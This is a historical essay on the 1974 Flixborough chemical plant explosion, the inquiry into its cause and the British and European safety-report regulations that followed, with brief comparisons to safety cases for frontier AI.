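# The 1974 Flixborough Explosion, Safety Reports and AI Safety Cases

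## The bypass pipe, the explosion and the inquiry, 1974–1975

A safety report is a document that the operator of a dangerous plant must send to a regulator, describing the plant's major hazards and how the operator controls them. A major hazard is an installation with enough dangerous material for one accident to threaten workers, the public or the environment. In a safety case, the developer or operator of a system argues step by step, from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. People who want developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to write safety cases point to older industries with similar duties. The explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974 comes up in that debate because Britain's compulsory safety reports for chemical plants trace back to it.

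The works stood among farms beside the River Trent, about three miles from Scunthorpe. Its operator, Nypro (UK), belonged to Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board, and made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. Most knowledge of the accident comes from the Court of Inquiry, a public investigation that the government set up under Roger Parker QC. The court sat for 70 days, heard 173 witnesses and signed its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), in April 1975.

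### The plant and the cracked reactor

One section of the works oxidised cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol, by passing air through it in the presence of a catalyst. Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the last, so that the liquid flowed through them by gravity. They ran at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², between eight and nine times atmospheric pressure. At ordinary pressure cyclohexane boils at about 80°C, so much of any large escape would flash into vapour. Each pass converted only about 6% of the cyclohexane and the rest went round again, so the plant held a large stock of hot liquid. Ralph King, a chemical engineer who had worked for Nypro's advisers, later put this stock at about 145 tonnes in Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on* (2000).

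Short pipes, 28 inches in diameter, connected the reactors. Each included a bellows, a flexible corrugated section designed to absorb expansion along its length but not to withstand sideways force. Safety valves were set to open at a pressure of 11 kg/cm².

On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The plant manager inspected it on the morning of 28 March and found a crack about six feet long in the outer steel shell. Metallurgists later attributed the crack to nitrates in cooling water that staff had sprayed on the plant to dilute small leaks. At a meeting that same morning, those present decided to remove Reactor 5, connect Reactors 4 and 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart with five reactors. According to the Department of Employment report, the discussion centred on resuming production with as little delay as possible. Only one person present, the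 area engineer A. B. Blackman, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or had checked the other five. Everyone treated the bypass as no more than "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that its ends would be at different heights.

The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, would have been best placed to object, but he had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet replaced him. A services engineer with electrical qualifications was coordinating the department. The managing director and the general works manager were both chemical engineers. Robert Skelton, who worked as a chemical engineer at the time and later taught at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that his own training had not covered the forces on pipe bends because they were considered a matter for mechanical engineers. Nypro knew it had a gap and had told its engineers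 they could call J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer with a Coal Board subsidiary, if they had problems, but nobody called him about the bypass. Hughes told the court that, if asked, he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first. The court thought the days this would have taken would probably have given someone time to see what was wrong with the pipe, though it could not be certain.

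The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Fitters welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg, a pipe with a step in the middle, and bolted it between the two existing bellows. Nypro's engineers had calculated that the pipe could carry the flow and had checked that it could hold the pressure as a simple straight pipe. They made no calculation for the bent pipe or for the bellows, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. They did not consult the British Standard, which required guides and anchors for pipework next to bellows of this kind, or the bellows maker's design guide, which warned against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support. Scaffold poles supported the bypass from below, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. Blackman had sketched a proper support fixed to the reactor plinth,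 but nobody built it and he did not insist on it.

Fitters worked quickly and finished the pipe by the evening of 29 March, and the section was running again by 4 am on 1 April. Before the restart, staff checked for leaks by filling the system with nitrogen, first to about 4 kg/cm² and then to 9. This showed that the joints were tight at roughly working pressure, but it did not test the assembly's strength, and it stopped well short of the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valves would open. The British Standard called for a water test at 1.3 times the "design pressure". It did not make clear whether that meant the working pressure or the safety valve setting, but the test pressure would have been above 11 kg/cm² either way (11.4 or 14.3). The court believed such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

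### The explosion

The bypass ran for two months without obvious trouble. On 29 May the operators shut the section down to mend a leak elsewhere, and early on Saturday 1 June they began to heat it up again. Nitrogen was short, so they had reason to vent as little gas as possible when the pressure rose. Late that morning, with the reactors still well below working temperature, the pressure reached about 9.2 kg/cm², and a technician vented some gas to bring it down. The court thought it quite possible that the pressure returned to that level in the afternoon with Reactors 4 and 6 at about 155°C, a more severe combination of pressure and temperature than the bypass had yet been under. Nobody can check this, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments and records.

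Shortly before 4.53 pm the bypass tore away, leaving two 28-inch holes. Cyclohexane poured out for about half a minute before the resulting cloud caught fire, possibly at the nearby hydrogen plant. The court estimated that the blast was equivalent to 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

According to the Department of Employment report, the explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others. Nobody died outside the works, but the police casualty bureau recorded 53 casualties there and hundreds more people had minor injuries. A preliminary survey counted 1,821 damaged houses and 167 damaged shops and factories. The blast destroyed the main office block, which was empty, but many more people would have been on the site on an ordinary working day.

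### The forces on the bypass

Pressure inside a bellows produces a thrust of PA along the pipe, where P is the pressure and A is the effective cross-sectional area of the bellows. In a straight pipe with a bellows at each end, the two thrusts act in opposite directions along the same line and cancel. In the dog-leg pipe, they acted along parallel lines separated by a vertical distance of 2e, which produced a turning moment of PA × 2e on the pipe.

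Only the bellows resisted the rotation, by pushing back sideways. Call the sideways force on each one F, and the distance between the centres of the two bellows 2L. The resisting moment is then F × 2L. Setting the two moments equal gives F × 2L = PA × 2e, or:

F = PAe/L

The court gave PA as about 38 tonnes at working pressure and F as about 2.8 tonnes. Dividing the first figure, 38,000 kg, by 8.8 kg/cm² gives about 4,300 cm², the area of a circle roughly 29 inches across. That fits a bellows with a 28-inch bore, since the corrugations make the effective area somewhat larger than the bore. The 20-inch pipe has a cross-section of only about 2,000 cm², so anyone who used the pipe's area instead of the bellows' would have underestimated the thrust by about half.

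The two forces together imply that e/L was about 0.07. If the offset 2e was the 14-inch step between neighbouring reactors, the centres of the bellows were nearly 16 feet apart, which is plausible for a gap that had held a reactor. Some later accounts confuse the thrust with the turning moment it produced. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives the 38 tonnes as the turning moment on the pipe, but in the court's analysis it is the thrust.

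The bellows should have carried no sideways force. A sideways force of 2.8 tonnes, though much smaller than 38 tonnes, could make them "squirm", the engineers' word for a sudden and permanent sideways distortion. The same forces also bent the pipe, most severely at the angled welds where it changed direction, and could make it buckle there.

### What the replica tests showed

At the time of the accident nobody could reliably calculate the pressure at which such an assembly would fail, so the court commissioned tests. The Safety in Mines Research Establishment, a government laboratory, built a copy of the bypass, installed it at Flixborough between Reactors 2 and 4, heated it electrically and weighted it with a chain to simulate the weight of the liquid. In six of the eight runs the pressure stayed at or below 8.8 kg/cm² and the assembly held. In the seventh, at 160°C and 9.8 kg/cm², both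 bellows squirmed but stayed gas-tight. In the eighth the researchers kept raising the pressure on the distorted assembly until one bellows burst at 14.6 kg/cm².

| Pressure (kg/cm²) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal working pressure |
| 9.0 | Nitrogen leak test before the April restart |
| 9.2 | Approximate peak on the morning of 1 June |
| 9.8 | Replica bellows squirm without leaking |
| 11.0 | Safety valves open |
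| 14.6 | Distorted replica bursts |

These results confirmed that the design was bad, but they did not reproduce the accident. The copy bent out of shape below the safety valve setting and tore only far above it, and there was no evidence that the plant had come near even 11 kg/cm². At Nottingham, engineers squirmed five bellows and needed 14.5 kg/cm² to open even a small crack in one of them. At Bretby, the replica pipe buckled only at 18.5 kg/cm² when cold. The Nottingham bellows squirmed at 11.2 to 11.6 kg/cm² at room temperature, so a water test at 11.4 would quite likely have visibly deformed the bellows, whether or not it broke them. This gives some support to the court's remark about the missing water test.

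Professor David Newland of the University of Sheffield proposed an explanation of how distortion could lead to rupture. When the lower bellows squirms, its volume grows, and fluid from the reactors keeps pushing into the extra space. The pipe swings round and gathers speed. When the bellows reaches the end of its travel, it abruptly stops its end of the pipe while the rest keeps moving, and the extra load can fold the pipe at the lower weld. The folding stretches both bellows, which lets the fluid add more energy, and tears them off. Newland estimated that each end of the pipe would by then be moving towards the other at about 40 mph.

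Newland's calculations implied, oddly, that stiff bellows were more dangerous than soft ones. Soft bellows squirm at a pressure too low to drive the rest of the sequence, while stiff ones squirm at a higher pressure and release more energy. The bellows in the replica were softer than average. The testers had also filled the reactors with water for safety, which left only a small volume of gas, so the pressure fell as soon as the bellows expanded. In the real plant it would have stayed almost constant. Because the replica was unrealistic in ways that mattered to Newland's mechanism, its failure to tear is weaker evidence than it first seems.

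Even so, the margin was small. Newland estimated that at 150°C, squirm had a 50% chance of leading to rupture at 9.9 kg/cm² and a low chance at 9.3 kg/cm². The court thought conditions during the final shift were probably about 9.2 kg/cm² at 155°C, close to the lower of those pressures.

### The 20-inch and 8-inch hypotheses

Investigators had also found a 50-inch split in an 8-inch pipe just behind the reactors. Dr John Cox, who was advising Nypro, argued that this pipe had burst first and that a small explosion of its contents had knocked the bypass down. Two experts retained by Nypro's insurers agreed with him. The theory explained why the bypass gave way that afternoon after lasting two months. A small explosion could have been enough, because the bypass was already close to squirming at working pressure. Readings of the upper atmosphere from Leicester University also indicated a smaller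 explosion about 48 seconds before the main one.

The court accepted the theory's first step, that two bolts on a valve in the 8-inch pipe had probably been loose before the accident, but had difficulty with the later steps. The theory required leaking fluid to catch fire inside the insulated box around the valve, and a jet of flame from the box to heat a nearby elbow in the pipe to about 925°C. At lower temperatures the steel would not have failed within 20 minutes, the longest the court thought such a fire could burn unnoticed. But the jet could not form without the box, which was made of aluminium and would have melted at about 650°C. A sensor within two feet of the flame should also have turned on the water sprays at 68°C. Dr Keith Gugan, one of the theory's main supporters, conceded under questioning that the sensor would very probably have detected the fire. Nypro's own metallurgists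 thought the damage most directly suggested that the fires after the main explosion had caused the split, though they said they could not exclude other explanations from the metal alone.

The Department of Employment report compares the 8-inch theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. Failure of the 20-inch bypass under internal pressure needed only "a single event of low probability", so the court preferred that explanation and ruled out any prior explosion. This is a convincing reason to prefer the bypass theory to the 8-inch theory, but it does not show that the bypass theory is likely in itself. The court admitted that its explanation "would readily be displaced if some greater probability" could be found, so a third theory could reopen the question without making the 8-inch theory more likely.

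### Later re-examinations

In September 1975, King published a possible cause of a sudden pressure rise in Reactor 4. Electricity shortages had led Nypro to stop the reactor stirrers in November 1973. When staff restarted them, they found the one in Reactor 4 bent and removed it. Without it, King argued, water could settle beneath the cyclohexane at the bottom of the reactor. Liquids that do not mix each exert their own vapour pressure, so the boundary between them boils at a lower temperature than either liquid would alone. In King's account, the boundary reached its boiling point at about 145°C and erupted. He presented the idea to chemical engineers in Nottingham that December in *Mechanism for a Transient Pressure Increase* (King, 1975). The court had dismissed the sudden internal pressure rises suggested to it, but it named only two causes, decomposing peroxides and an accidental release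 of nitrogen.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later paid for experiments on King's theory. Turney reports that mixing water with hot cyclohexane produced a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar. Added to the working pressure, this gives nearly 13 kg/cm², less than it took to burst the squirmed replica but well above the 10.6 kg/cm² at which Newland gave jack-knifing a high probability. Water could therefore have supplied the extra pressure that the court's mechanism lacked. However, the tests used a calorimeter and a laboratory-scale vessel, and *Interaction Between Water and Hot Cyclohexane in Closed Vessels* (2001), which reports them, concludes that only larger experiments could establish how far water contributed. The layer of water was also King's inference from the plant's history.

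The Society of Operations Engineers' *Flixborough revisited* (Tinham, 2014) describes two more theories discussed at a 2007 conference at University College London. Cox still held that the 8-inch pipe had failed first. His evidence included a soot-covered fan rotor found 50 metres away, which he said a witness had seen in flight before the main blast. Professor Jim Venart of the University of New Brunswick thought that flow through the poorly restrained bypass had made it vibrate until one bellows tore from fatigue. The court had some evidence against this, since the Nottingham engineers could not make a crack in a bellows grow by applying a varying load. The bellows manufacturer disputed Venart's account of the vibration, and *Flixborough revisited* also describes his simulations as disputed.

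None of this has settled the cause. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still says that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture, an explanation the court rejected. But the argument has been much more about what set off the failure than about the bypass itself. Cox, the court's most persistent critic, said of the pipe that "it was wrong in every way in terms of design and construction". King thought that a well-built plant would probably have survived the eruption he proposed.

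### Cause and blame

The court blamed many people "at and below Board level" for the design, support and testing of the bypass, but declined to divide the blame between individuals. It cleared the fitters, who had properly done the work they were asked to do, and the control room staff, who had let the pressure rise no higher than careful operators might have. It found no evidence that Nypro had put production before safety. In the court's view, people had overlooked a danger because they wanted to restart the plant, and nobody had knowingly accepted one.

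The court found nothing to suggest that the works as first designed and built "created any unacceptable risk", a passage that the junior employment minister, Harold Walker, read to the House of Commons on 12 May 1975 (Hansard, 1975). The finding was limited because the court had deliberately left general questions of siting and layout to an expert committee that the government was setting up. The court also reported that nobody involved in the design had imagined a major disaster happening in an instant, and that the control room stood close to the reactors. The safety specialist Trevor Kletz was more critical at the 2007 conference, calling it "bad engineering" to keep hundreds of tonnes of flammable liquid under pressure for a 6% yield per pass.

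The court attributed the explosion to the work done at the end of March. It concluded that the plant was well designed but that Nypro had introduced "a modification which destroyed its integrity", after which "disaster might have occurred at any time".

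## From an expert committee to compulsory safety reports, 1974–1984

Two days after the explosion, Michael Foot, the Secretary of State for Employment, promised a public inquiry into all the issues it raised. By 27 June 1974 he had decided to split the work. He told the House of Commons that the Court of Inquiry would establish the causes of the disaster and advise on any immediate lessons, while a separate committee of experts would look at the dangers of large plants in general (Hansard, 1974). Investigating Flixborough alone could not show which other British sites were dangerous or what rules they needed.

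### The committee and its strategy

The Health and Safety Commission, the new body that oversaw HSE, appointed the experts as the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards (ACMH). Foot published its terms of reference on 4 November 1974. According to Hansard (1974), the committee was to identify types of installation, excluding nuclear ones, that could "present major hazards to employees or the public or the environment". It was also to advise on controls over their siting, layout, design, operation and maintenance, and over other development nearby.

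The ACMH reported in 1976, 1979 and 1984. Its first report proposed a three-part strategy of identification, prevention and control, and mitigation. Alun Williams, who worked at HSE, described this strategy in *Major Hazards* in 1992. For identification, the committee listed dangerous substances and set a threshold quantity for each, above which an accident might do serious harm outside the site. An operator holding more than that quantity would have to recognise the hazard and notify the authorities. For prevention and control, the operator would assess what could go wrong, how likely it was and what would follow, and choose precautions accordingly. Mitigation meant limiting the harm if an accident happened anyway, by keeping housing away from dangerous sites, preparing emergency plans on and off the site, and telling neighbours what to do.

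### Draft rules and trial surveys

On 16 June 1978 the Commission published draft regulations on notification and hazard surveys. The draft sorted sites by how much dangerous material they held. Operators of some sites would only have to notify HSE, others would also have to survey their hazards, and a third group would face a detailed assessment.

HSE carried out a few surveys along these lines, and some companies submitted their own, before the law required them. In *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations*, A. C. Barrell set out what HSE expected and what it had received. He wanted a survey to cover the plant, the people running it and the population around it. He asked whether the operator had found every cause of a runaway reaction, whether the instruments would detect a fault in time, and how much of an escaping liquid would become airborne. He also asked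 whether managers were applying enough expertise to the plant and whether they had a system for controlling modifications, two questions Nypro would have struggled to answer in March 1974.

Companies had looked for hazards in four ways. Some managers discussed the plant informally, which Barrell thought likely to miss important things and justified only for simple plants. Others used checklists, which were rigid and might not suit the plant. In a better method, a team used "guide words" to go through a diagram of the plant, asking what would happen if a pipe carried too much material, too little, or the wrong kind. The most thorough method was fault tree analysis, in which engineers traced an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it and estimated their probabilities. Barrell considered this generally reliable but slow and expensive, though some British plants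 were dangerous and complicated enough to need it.

He was more concerned about assumptions. In a significant number of surveys, companies had given no data or references for their key assumptions, and HSE could check them only with disproportionate effort. Some companies listed dangers such as corrosion, runaway reaction and operator error without explanation. Others examined only a few items on their list in detail. This gave the impression that management thought the rest insignificant, but the companies gave no reasons. Companies often failed to mention seemingly obvious points, such as whether valves would fail safe.

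Barrell wanted companies to state the size of leak they had assumed and why, justify any limit on how long it would last, and give the source of any failure statistics. Since many companies would need the same assumptions in areas where scientific knowledge was limited, he proposed that HSE and industry agree at an early stage which ones were acceptable. His account shows that a company could list many hazards in a document and still leave the regulator unable to judge whether the plant was safe. He did not say how many surveys HSE had seen, so it is unclear how common each fault was.

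The government brought in the strategy in stages. The Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982 required operators to notify HSE of any site with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. Barrell reports in *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards* that the regulations covered about 1,750 sites by the end of 1984. He accepted that any cut-off was arbitrary, since 24 tonnes of butane were hardly less dangerous than 26. Williams describes the planned next stage, a set of Hazard Survey Regulations that would have required anyone handling at least ten times the threshold quantity to survey the hazards and precautions in detail and send the results to HSE. They never came into force because European law overtook them.

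### The Seveso Directive

In 1976 a runaway reaction at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, which is highly toxic. Williams reports that it contaminated almost 2,000 hectares and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals. The European Parliament then pressed the European Commission to act, as a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1980).

British and European drafts developed side by side for several years. In May 1978, a month before the British draft appeared, the European proposal was still under informal discussion. A minister gave an assurance that the HSE officials taking part were "well aware of the need for compatibility" with rules based on the ACMH's first report (Hansard, 1978). The government dropped its separate survey regulations when it became clear that a directive was coming. But it went ahead with the 1982 notification rules because,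 as a minister later explained, it had doubted whether the Community would act in time.

The Council of the European Communities adopted its *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities*, usually called the Seveso Directive, on 24 June 1982. Manufacturers within its scope had to be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they had identified their major accident hazards, taken appropriate safety measures, and trained and equipped their workers. Those with larger quantities of listed substances also had to submit detailed written information. The directive did not cover nuclear and military installations, explosives manufacture or mining.

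The Directive also required that, if a plant modification could significantly affect major accident hazards, the manufacturer revise its safety measures and, if necessary, inform the authorities in advance. This duty addressed a problem close to the one at Flixborough, but it depended on somebody recognising that a change was significant. Nypro's staff had regarded the bypass as routine plumbing, so even under this rule they might well not have informed the authorities.

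### What the CIMAH Regulations required

The government laid the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH) before Parliament on 18 December 1984 to put the Directive into British law. Peter Bottomley, a junior employment minister, told MPs that operators of the larger installations would have to submit "a written report, or safety case" (Hansard, 1984). Barrell also called the document a safety case. So officials were using "report" and "safety case" interchangeably, although a description of hazards and precautions need not amount to a structured argument that a plant is safe. MacDonald and Varney, in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH)*, later contrasted the mainly descriptive CIMAH reports with the justification required under the 1999 rules.

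Regulation 7 contained the duty to report. Williams says that the report had to give details of:

- the dangerous substances on the site
- the installation
- the management system
- the major accidents that could happen
- the measures taken to prevent and control them and to minimise their effects.

The Directive's own list was more specific on some points, including the usual weather conditions, the greatest number of people working on the site, and the conditions under which a major accident could occur. But it had no heading for the management system and included only arrangements to keep safety equipment available and the names of those responsible for safety. Britain therefore seems to have added the management system to the list, which matters because the absence of a qualified works engineer had contributed to the failure at Flixborough.

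Operators of new sites had to submit the report at least three months before starting up, while existing sites had until 8 July 1989. Barrell wrote that operators would have to update the report every three years, or sooner if circumstances changed. HSE could ask for more information, but had no duty to accept or reject the report. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, Lord Cullen's official inquiry recommended that safety cases for offshore installations should broadly follow Regulation 7 (Mansfield, 1992).

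According to Williams, the written report worried industry more than anything else in the regulations. Companies and HSE argued over its scope, how much detail it needed, how far operators had to work out the consequences of an accident, and whether they had to put numbers on the risks. They also disagreed about whether a company would have to fit new safety devices to equipment that was already running if a report revealed a risk. These arguments were partly about cost, because reports took a lot of work to write and evaluate.

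It was also unclear which sites had to report. Barrell counted about 250 sites with large inventories and another 1,000 or so with smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials. He thought the regulations would require reports from both groups, and asked whether 1,000 reports from the smaller sites would be a good use of scarce resources. But in February 1985, Bottomley told the Commons that the regulations covered only the 250 most dangerous sites. According to Hansard's *Industrial Hazards Control*, 29 companies had submitted safety cases by the end of March 1986 and another 243 still had to do so, a total much closer to Bottomley's figure than to Barrell's.

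HSE had received 331 reports by August 1989. According to an answer in Hansard (1991), HSE had examined 325 of them and found that 86 fully met the regulations' content requirements. The answer did not specify what the others lacked, so it is unclear whether they had the faults Barrell found in the trial surveys.

### The debate of February 1985

John Prescott, speaking for the Labour opposition, moved to annul the regulations because he thought they did too little. According to Hansard, he said that the ACMH's first report had identified 5,000 sites needing some form of control, and that the 1982 rules had reduced this to 1,600 and the new regulations to 250. He also pointed out that the number of HSE inspectors had fallen from 964 in 1979 to 824 in 1984, although the law was about to add to their work. Government supporters replied that many more than 250 sites had to be able to show they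 had identified and controlled their hazards, even if they did not have to write a report. The motion failed by 140 votes to 40.

Prescott also claimed that the regulations would not have covered Flixborough itself. Nobody in the debate tested this, but we can check it roughly against the Directive's thresholds. Cyclohexane under pressure at 155°C falls within the Directive's category of flammable liquids made hazardous by their processing conditions, for which the reporting threshold was 200 tonnes. King estimated that the process held 145 tonnes, which would put the plant below the threshold. But Kletz spoke of hundreds of tonnes under pressure, and the Directive required manufacturers to add together the quantities in installations less than 500 metres apart, so the total could have exceeded 200 tonnes. Prescott may therefore have been right that the plant would not have needed a written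 report, but he was probably wrong about the regulations as a whole, because the Directive's general duty applied to oxidation processes with no minimum quantity.

### Flixborough, Seveso and nuclear practice

Official concern about major hazards predated Flixborough, though accounts of these rules often begin with the explosion. MacDonald and Varney, for example, trace the framework in Britain and elsewhere in Europe to the ACMH, which the government set up because of Flixborough. Barrell dates the concern to the Chief Inspector of Factories' annual report for 1967, which drew attention to the danger that large chemical plants posed to the public. In 1972 a committee on workplace safety under Lord Robens suggested a specialist unit to investigate major hazards. Barrell thought Flixborough did more than any other event to focus attention on these hazards and create the political will to control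 them.

The Robens committee also led to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which the ACMH recommended that the government make its regulations. Peter Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, points out that the Act came from a planned review and was not a response to the explosion, although it became law two months later. He also traces the approach behind CIMAH to the Robens principle that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them. This would explain why the operator, not the inspector, had to write the report.

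Nuclear safety cases are older still. Wilkinson writes that the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, and that a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. However, he was describing the system in 2002 and does not say when regulators introduced that condition. His account also does not show that the ACMH copied nuclear practice. By 1984 HSE's major hazards unit was paying the Atomic Energy Authority's safety directorate about £730,000 a year for project work on chemical and other industrial hazards. This shows that nuclear specialists helped with risk assessment, but it came too late to explain the committee's 1976 strategy.

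Prescott told the Commons that the regulations stemmed from Seveso. *Major accident hazards* (2022), a guide from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, also names Seveso as the accident that prompted the Community to legislate. This is correct as an account of the legal duty, since CIMAH implemented a European directive. But Prescott also said that Flixborough had led to the committees that considered what rules Britain needed, and he complained that waiting for Europe had delayed action at home.

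Williams argued that Britain had also influenced the Community, which had adopted large parts of the British approach to major hazards. He worked for HSE, which had taken part in the negotiations, so he had an interest in saying so. The text of the Directive gives his claim some support. For stored substances it set a lower threshold for general duties and a higher one for written information, much like the British plan for notification and surveys. In five of the nine entries on its storage list, including ammonia and liquid oxygen, the higher threshold was exactly ten times the lower, the same ratio that Britain had planned to use. Ten is an obvious number, so the match is only suggestive. But the Directive left out the British plan's controls on building near dangerous sites and, according to MacDonald and Varney, covered the environment, which the original British proposals had not.

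The ACMH and its strategy are the parts of this history that depended most on Flixborough. Britain would probably have required something like a safety report even without Seveso, because the Commission had already published draft survey rules. Without Flixborough, Britain would still have had to implement any directive that followed Seveso, but its officials would have negotiated it without the ACMH's work to draw on.

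## Controlling plant changes and testing safety reports, 1975 to the present

If Nypro had written a safety report in 1973, it would have described six reactors joined by short 28-inch pipes, in a plant the Court of Inquiry later called well designed. By 1 April 1974 that description would have been wrong. A safety report protects people only if it stays true when the plant changes, and developers who update an AI model after assessing it face the same difficulty. Industry and regulators have tried to address this by controlling plant changes and requiring operators to revise their reports.

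### From two recommendations to a procedure

Turney (2014) recounts in *Flixborough* that the court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a pressure system containing hazardous materials, a competent person recognised by the authorities inspect and test the system before it is used again. Turney points out that these recommendations do not cover everything that matters when a plant or process changes.

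In 1975, an article in the first issue of the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, made a broader proposal. It recommended that every works have a system for checking spending proposals, "however small", for wrong materials and unforeseen effects on safety equipment. It also recommended a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for minor modifications and for changes to process conditions, operating procedures and materials. HAZOP is the "guide word" method that Barrell described. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), it began at the chemical company ICI in the early 1960s, when three people spent three days a week for four months studying the design of a phenol plant. Engineers outside ICI could first take a course in the method in 1974, soon after the explosion, and that course was fully booked.

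Trevor Kletz became ICI's first technical safety adviser in 1968, according to a review of his memoir, *By Accident … A Life Preventing Them in Industry*. From February 1975, managers and engineers in ICI's petrochemicals division met nearly every week to discuss incidents in which a modification had had unforeseen results. The meetings began two months before the court signed its report, so ICI was not simply carrying out the court's recommendations. Kletz summarised the group's discussions and recommendations in a safety newsletter in January 1976. He applied the same principles to changes of catalyst, raw material or operating conditions.

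These practices, which require people to review, test and approve a modification before using it, became known as management of change. American law has required management of change since 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its rule on process safety management. Employers handling highly hazardous chemicals must have written procedures for every change except a "replacement in kind", meaning a like-for-like swap. The procedures must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. In Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (COMAH) require operators of the most hazardous sites to review their safety reports before any modification that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* also gives the Chemical Industries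 Association's advice that companies should formally manage all modifications, whether to procedures, equipment, people or substances.

### The bypass under a modern procedure

Companies arrange the steps differently, but a typical procedure would have applied to the Flixborough bypass roughly as follows.

| Step | What happened in 1974 | Would it have stopped the bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Register the change, even if temporary | Staff treated it as routine plumbing | Not by itself, but it would have triggered the other steps |
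| Design it to the original standard | Engineers drew it in chalk and did not calculate the forces on the bent pipe or bellows | Very probably, with a mechanical engineer |
| Study the hazards | The meeting did not discuss possible design problems | Possibly |
| Get written approval from a qualified person | The works engineer's post was vacant and nobody called Hughes | Probably |
| Inspect and test before restart | Staff tested for leaks at up to 9 kg/cm² | Almost certainly, in the court's view, with the water test in the British Standard |
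| Update records and train staff | The plant restarted within days | No |

Registration matters because it does not depend on anyone sensing danger, as a rule covering only "significant" modifications does. Staff would have had to register the 20-inch pipe that replaced a reactor because it was plainly not a like-for-like replacement. *Flixborough—30 Years Ago* (2004), a Center for Chemical Process Safety bulletin for American plant workers, accordingly advises evaluating every change, including temporary ones.

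A hazard study is less certain to have worked. Its guide words would have prompted questions about flow, which Nypro's engineers had already checked. A team of only chemical engineers might well have missed the sideways force on the bellows, which a mechanical engineer would have been much more likely to notice. The pressure test could have exposed the weakness even if nobody understood the cause. Turney concludes that a procedure like the one in the 1975 article, combined with the court's recommendations on design, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

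### Changes that nobody recognises

Turney also doubts that even a modern procedure would necessarily trigger a review of a change like the works engineer's resignation. It was one of the most important changes at Flixborough, but nobody at Nypro had proposed it. He argues that a company must be able to cover the loss of any one person, using consultants if necessary. The court had made a similar recommendation, that managers take special care over decisions that would normally fall to the holder of a vacant post.

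Kletz (2003) wrote in *The Management of Organisational Change* that companies soon extended their control of changes from equipment to processes, but took several decades to realise that reorganisations could also have unforeseen effects.

Some physical changes are just as easy to miss. When Nypro's staff sprayed the plant with water, which later cracked Reactor 5, they probably saw this as a way to cope with leaks, not as a modification. Formal procedures have also failed to prevent accidents caused by changes that are easier to recognise. Turney cites poor control of changes at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994 and at the Conoco Phillips refinery on the Humber in 2001.

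### From submission to acceptance

HSE had no duty to accept or reject CIMAH safety reports. It also had no specific criteria for doing so, according to *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* by Shaun Welsh, who worked in HSE's major hazards unit. Its assessors checked whether each report contained enough information, which Welsh called "a test of the evidence not the activity". A report could pass even if it revealed weak safety measures, because inspectors could then use it to decide what to examine on site.

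Welsh also listed the common failings of the early reports, which probably help explain why HSE had found so few of them fully satisfactory. Many companies dismissed severe but unlikely accidents as "non credible" without justification. Others assumed that automatic shutdown systems and operators would always respond correctly, which made the accidents they analysed smaller and shorter. Some reports misstated how much dangerous material was on site and where it was. Many companies had done much more analysis than they put in their reports, so a poor report did not always mean a poorly run plant. Welsh thought most reports had corrected these problems by the late 1990s.

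The Piper Alpha disaster led to a stricter system offshore. Mansfield's *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* describes several requirements that Lord Cullen's inquiry added to the CIMAH model. Operators would have to analyse the risk of fire, whether emergency systems would survive an accident, how smoke and gas might enter the living quarters, and how people would escape. They would also have to calculate the risks to a temporary refuge where the crew could shelter. These requirements reflected conditions on a platform, where people sleep close to the hazard and cannot walk away. Mansfield estimated that offshore workers were exposed to the risk for about 4,000 hours a year, twice as long as workers onshore.

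The proposed offshore regulations also made HSE responsible for accepting each safety case. Wilkinson explains that, once the regulator has accepted a case, it is an offence to operate the installation in any way other than the case describes. The regulator can therefore enforce the precautions that the operator itself described.

Acceptance also has drawbacks. Wilkinson reports that HSE inspectors at first pressed for a lot of detail because they found vague statements hard to judge or enforce. This made the documents longer and less useful to the operator's own staff. The safety cases for some older nuclear installations ran to thousands of documents. He also warns that if a regulator accepts a safety case and the installation later has an accident, the public may blame the regulator.

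### What COMAH added

COMAH replaced CIMAH in 1999 and implemented a second Seveso Directive. T. J. Britton of HSE estimated that about 350 "top-tier" sites, which held the largest quantities of dangerous substances, would need a safety report. Britton wrote in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports* that operators had to use the report to demonstrate that they had taken all measures necessary to prevent a major accident. This requirement brought the safety report closer to a safety case.

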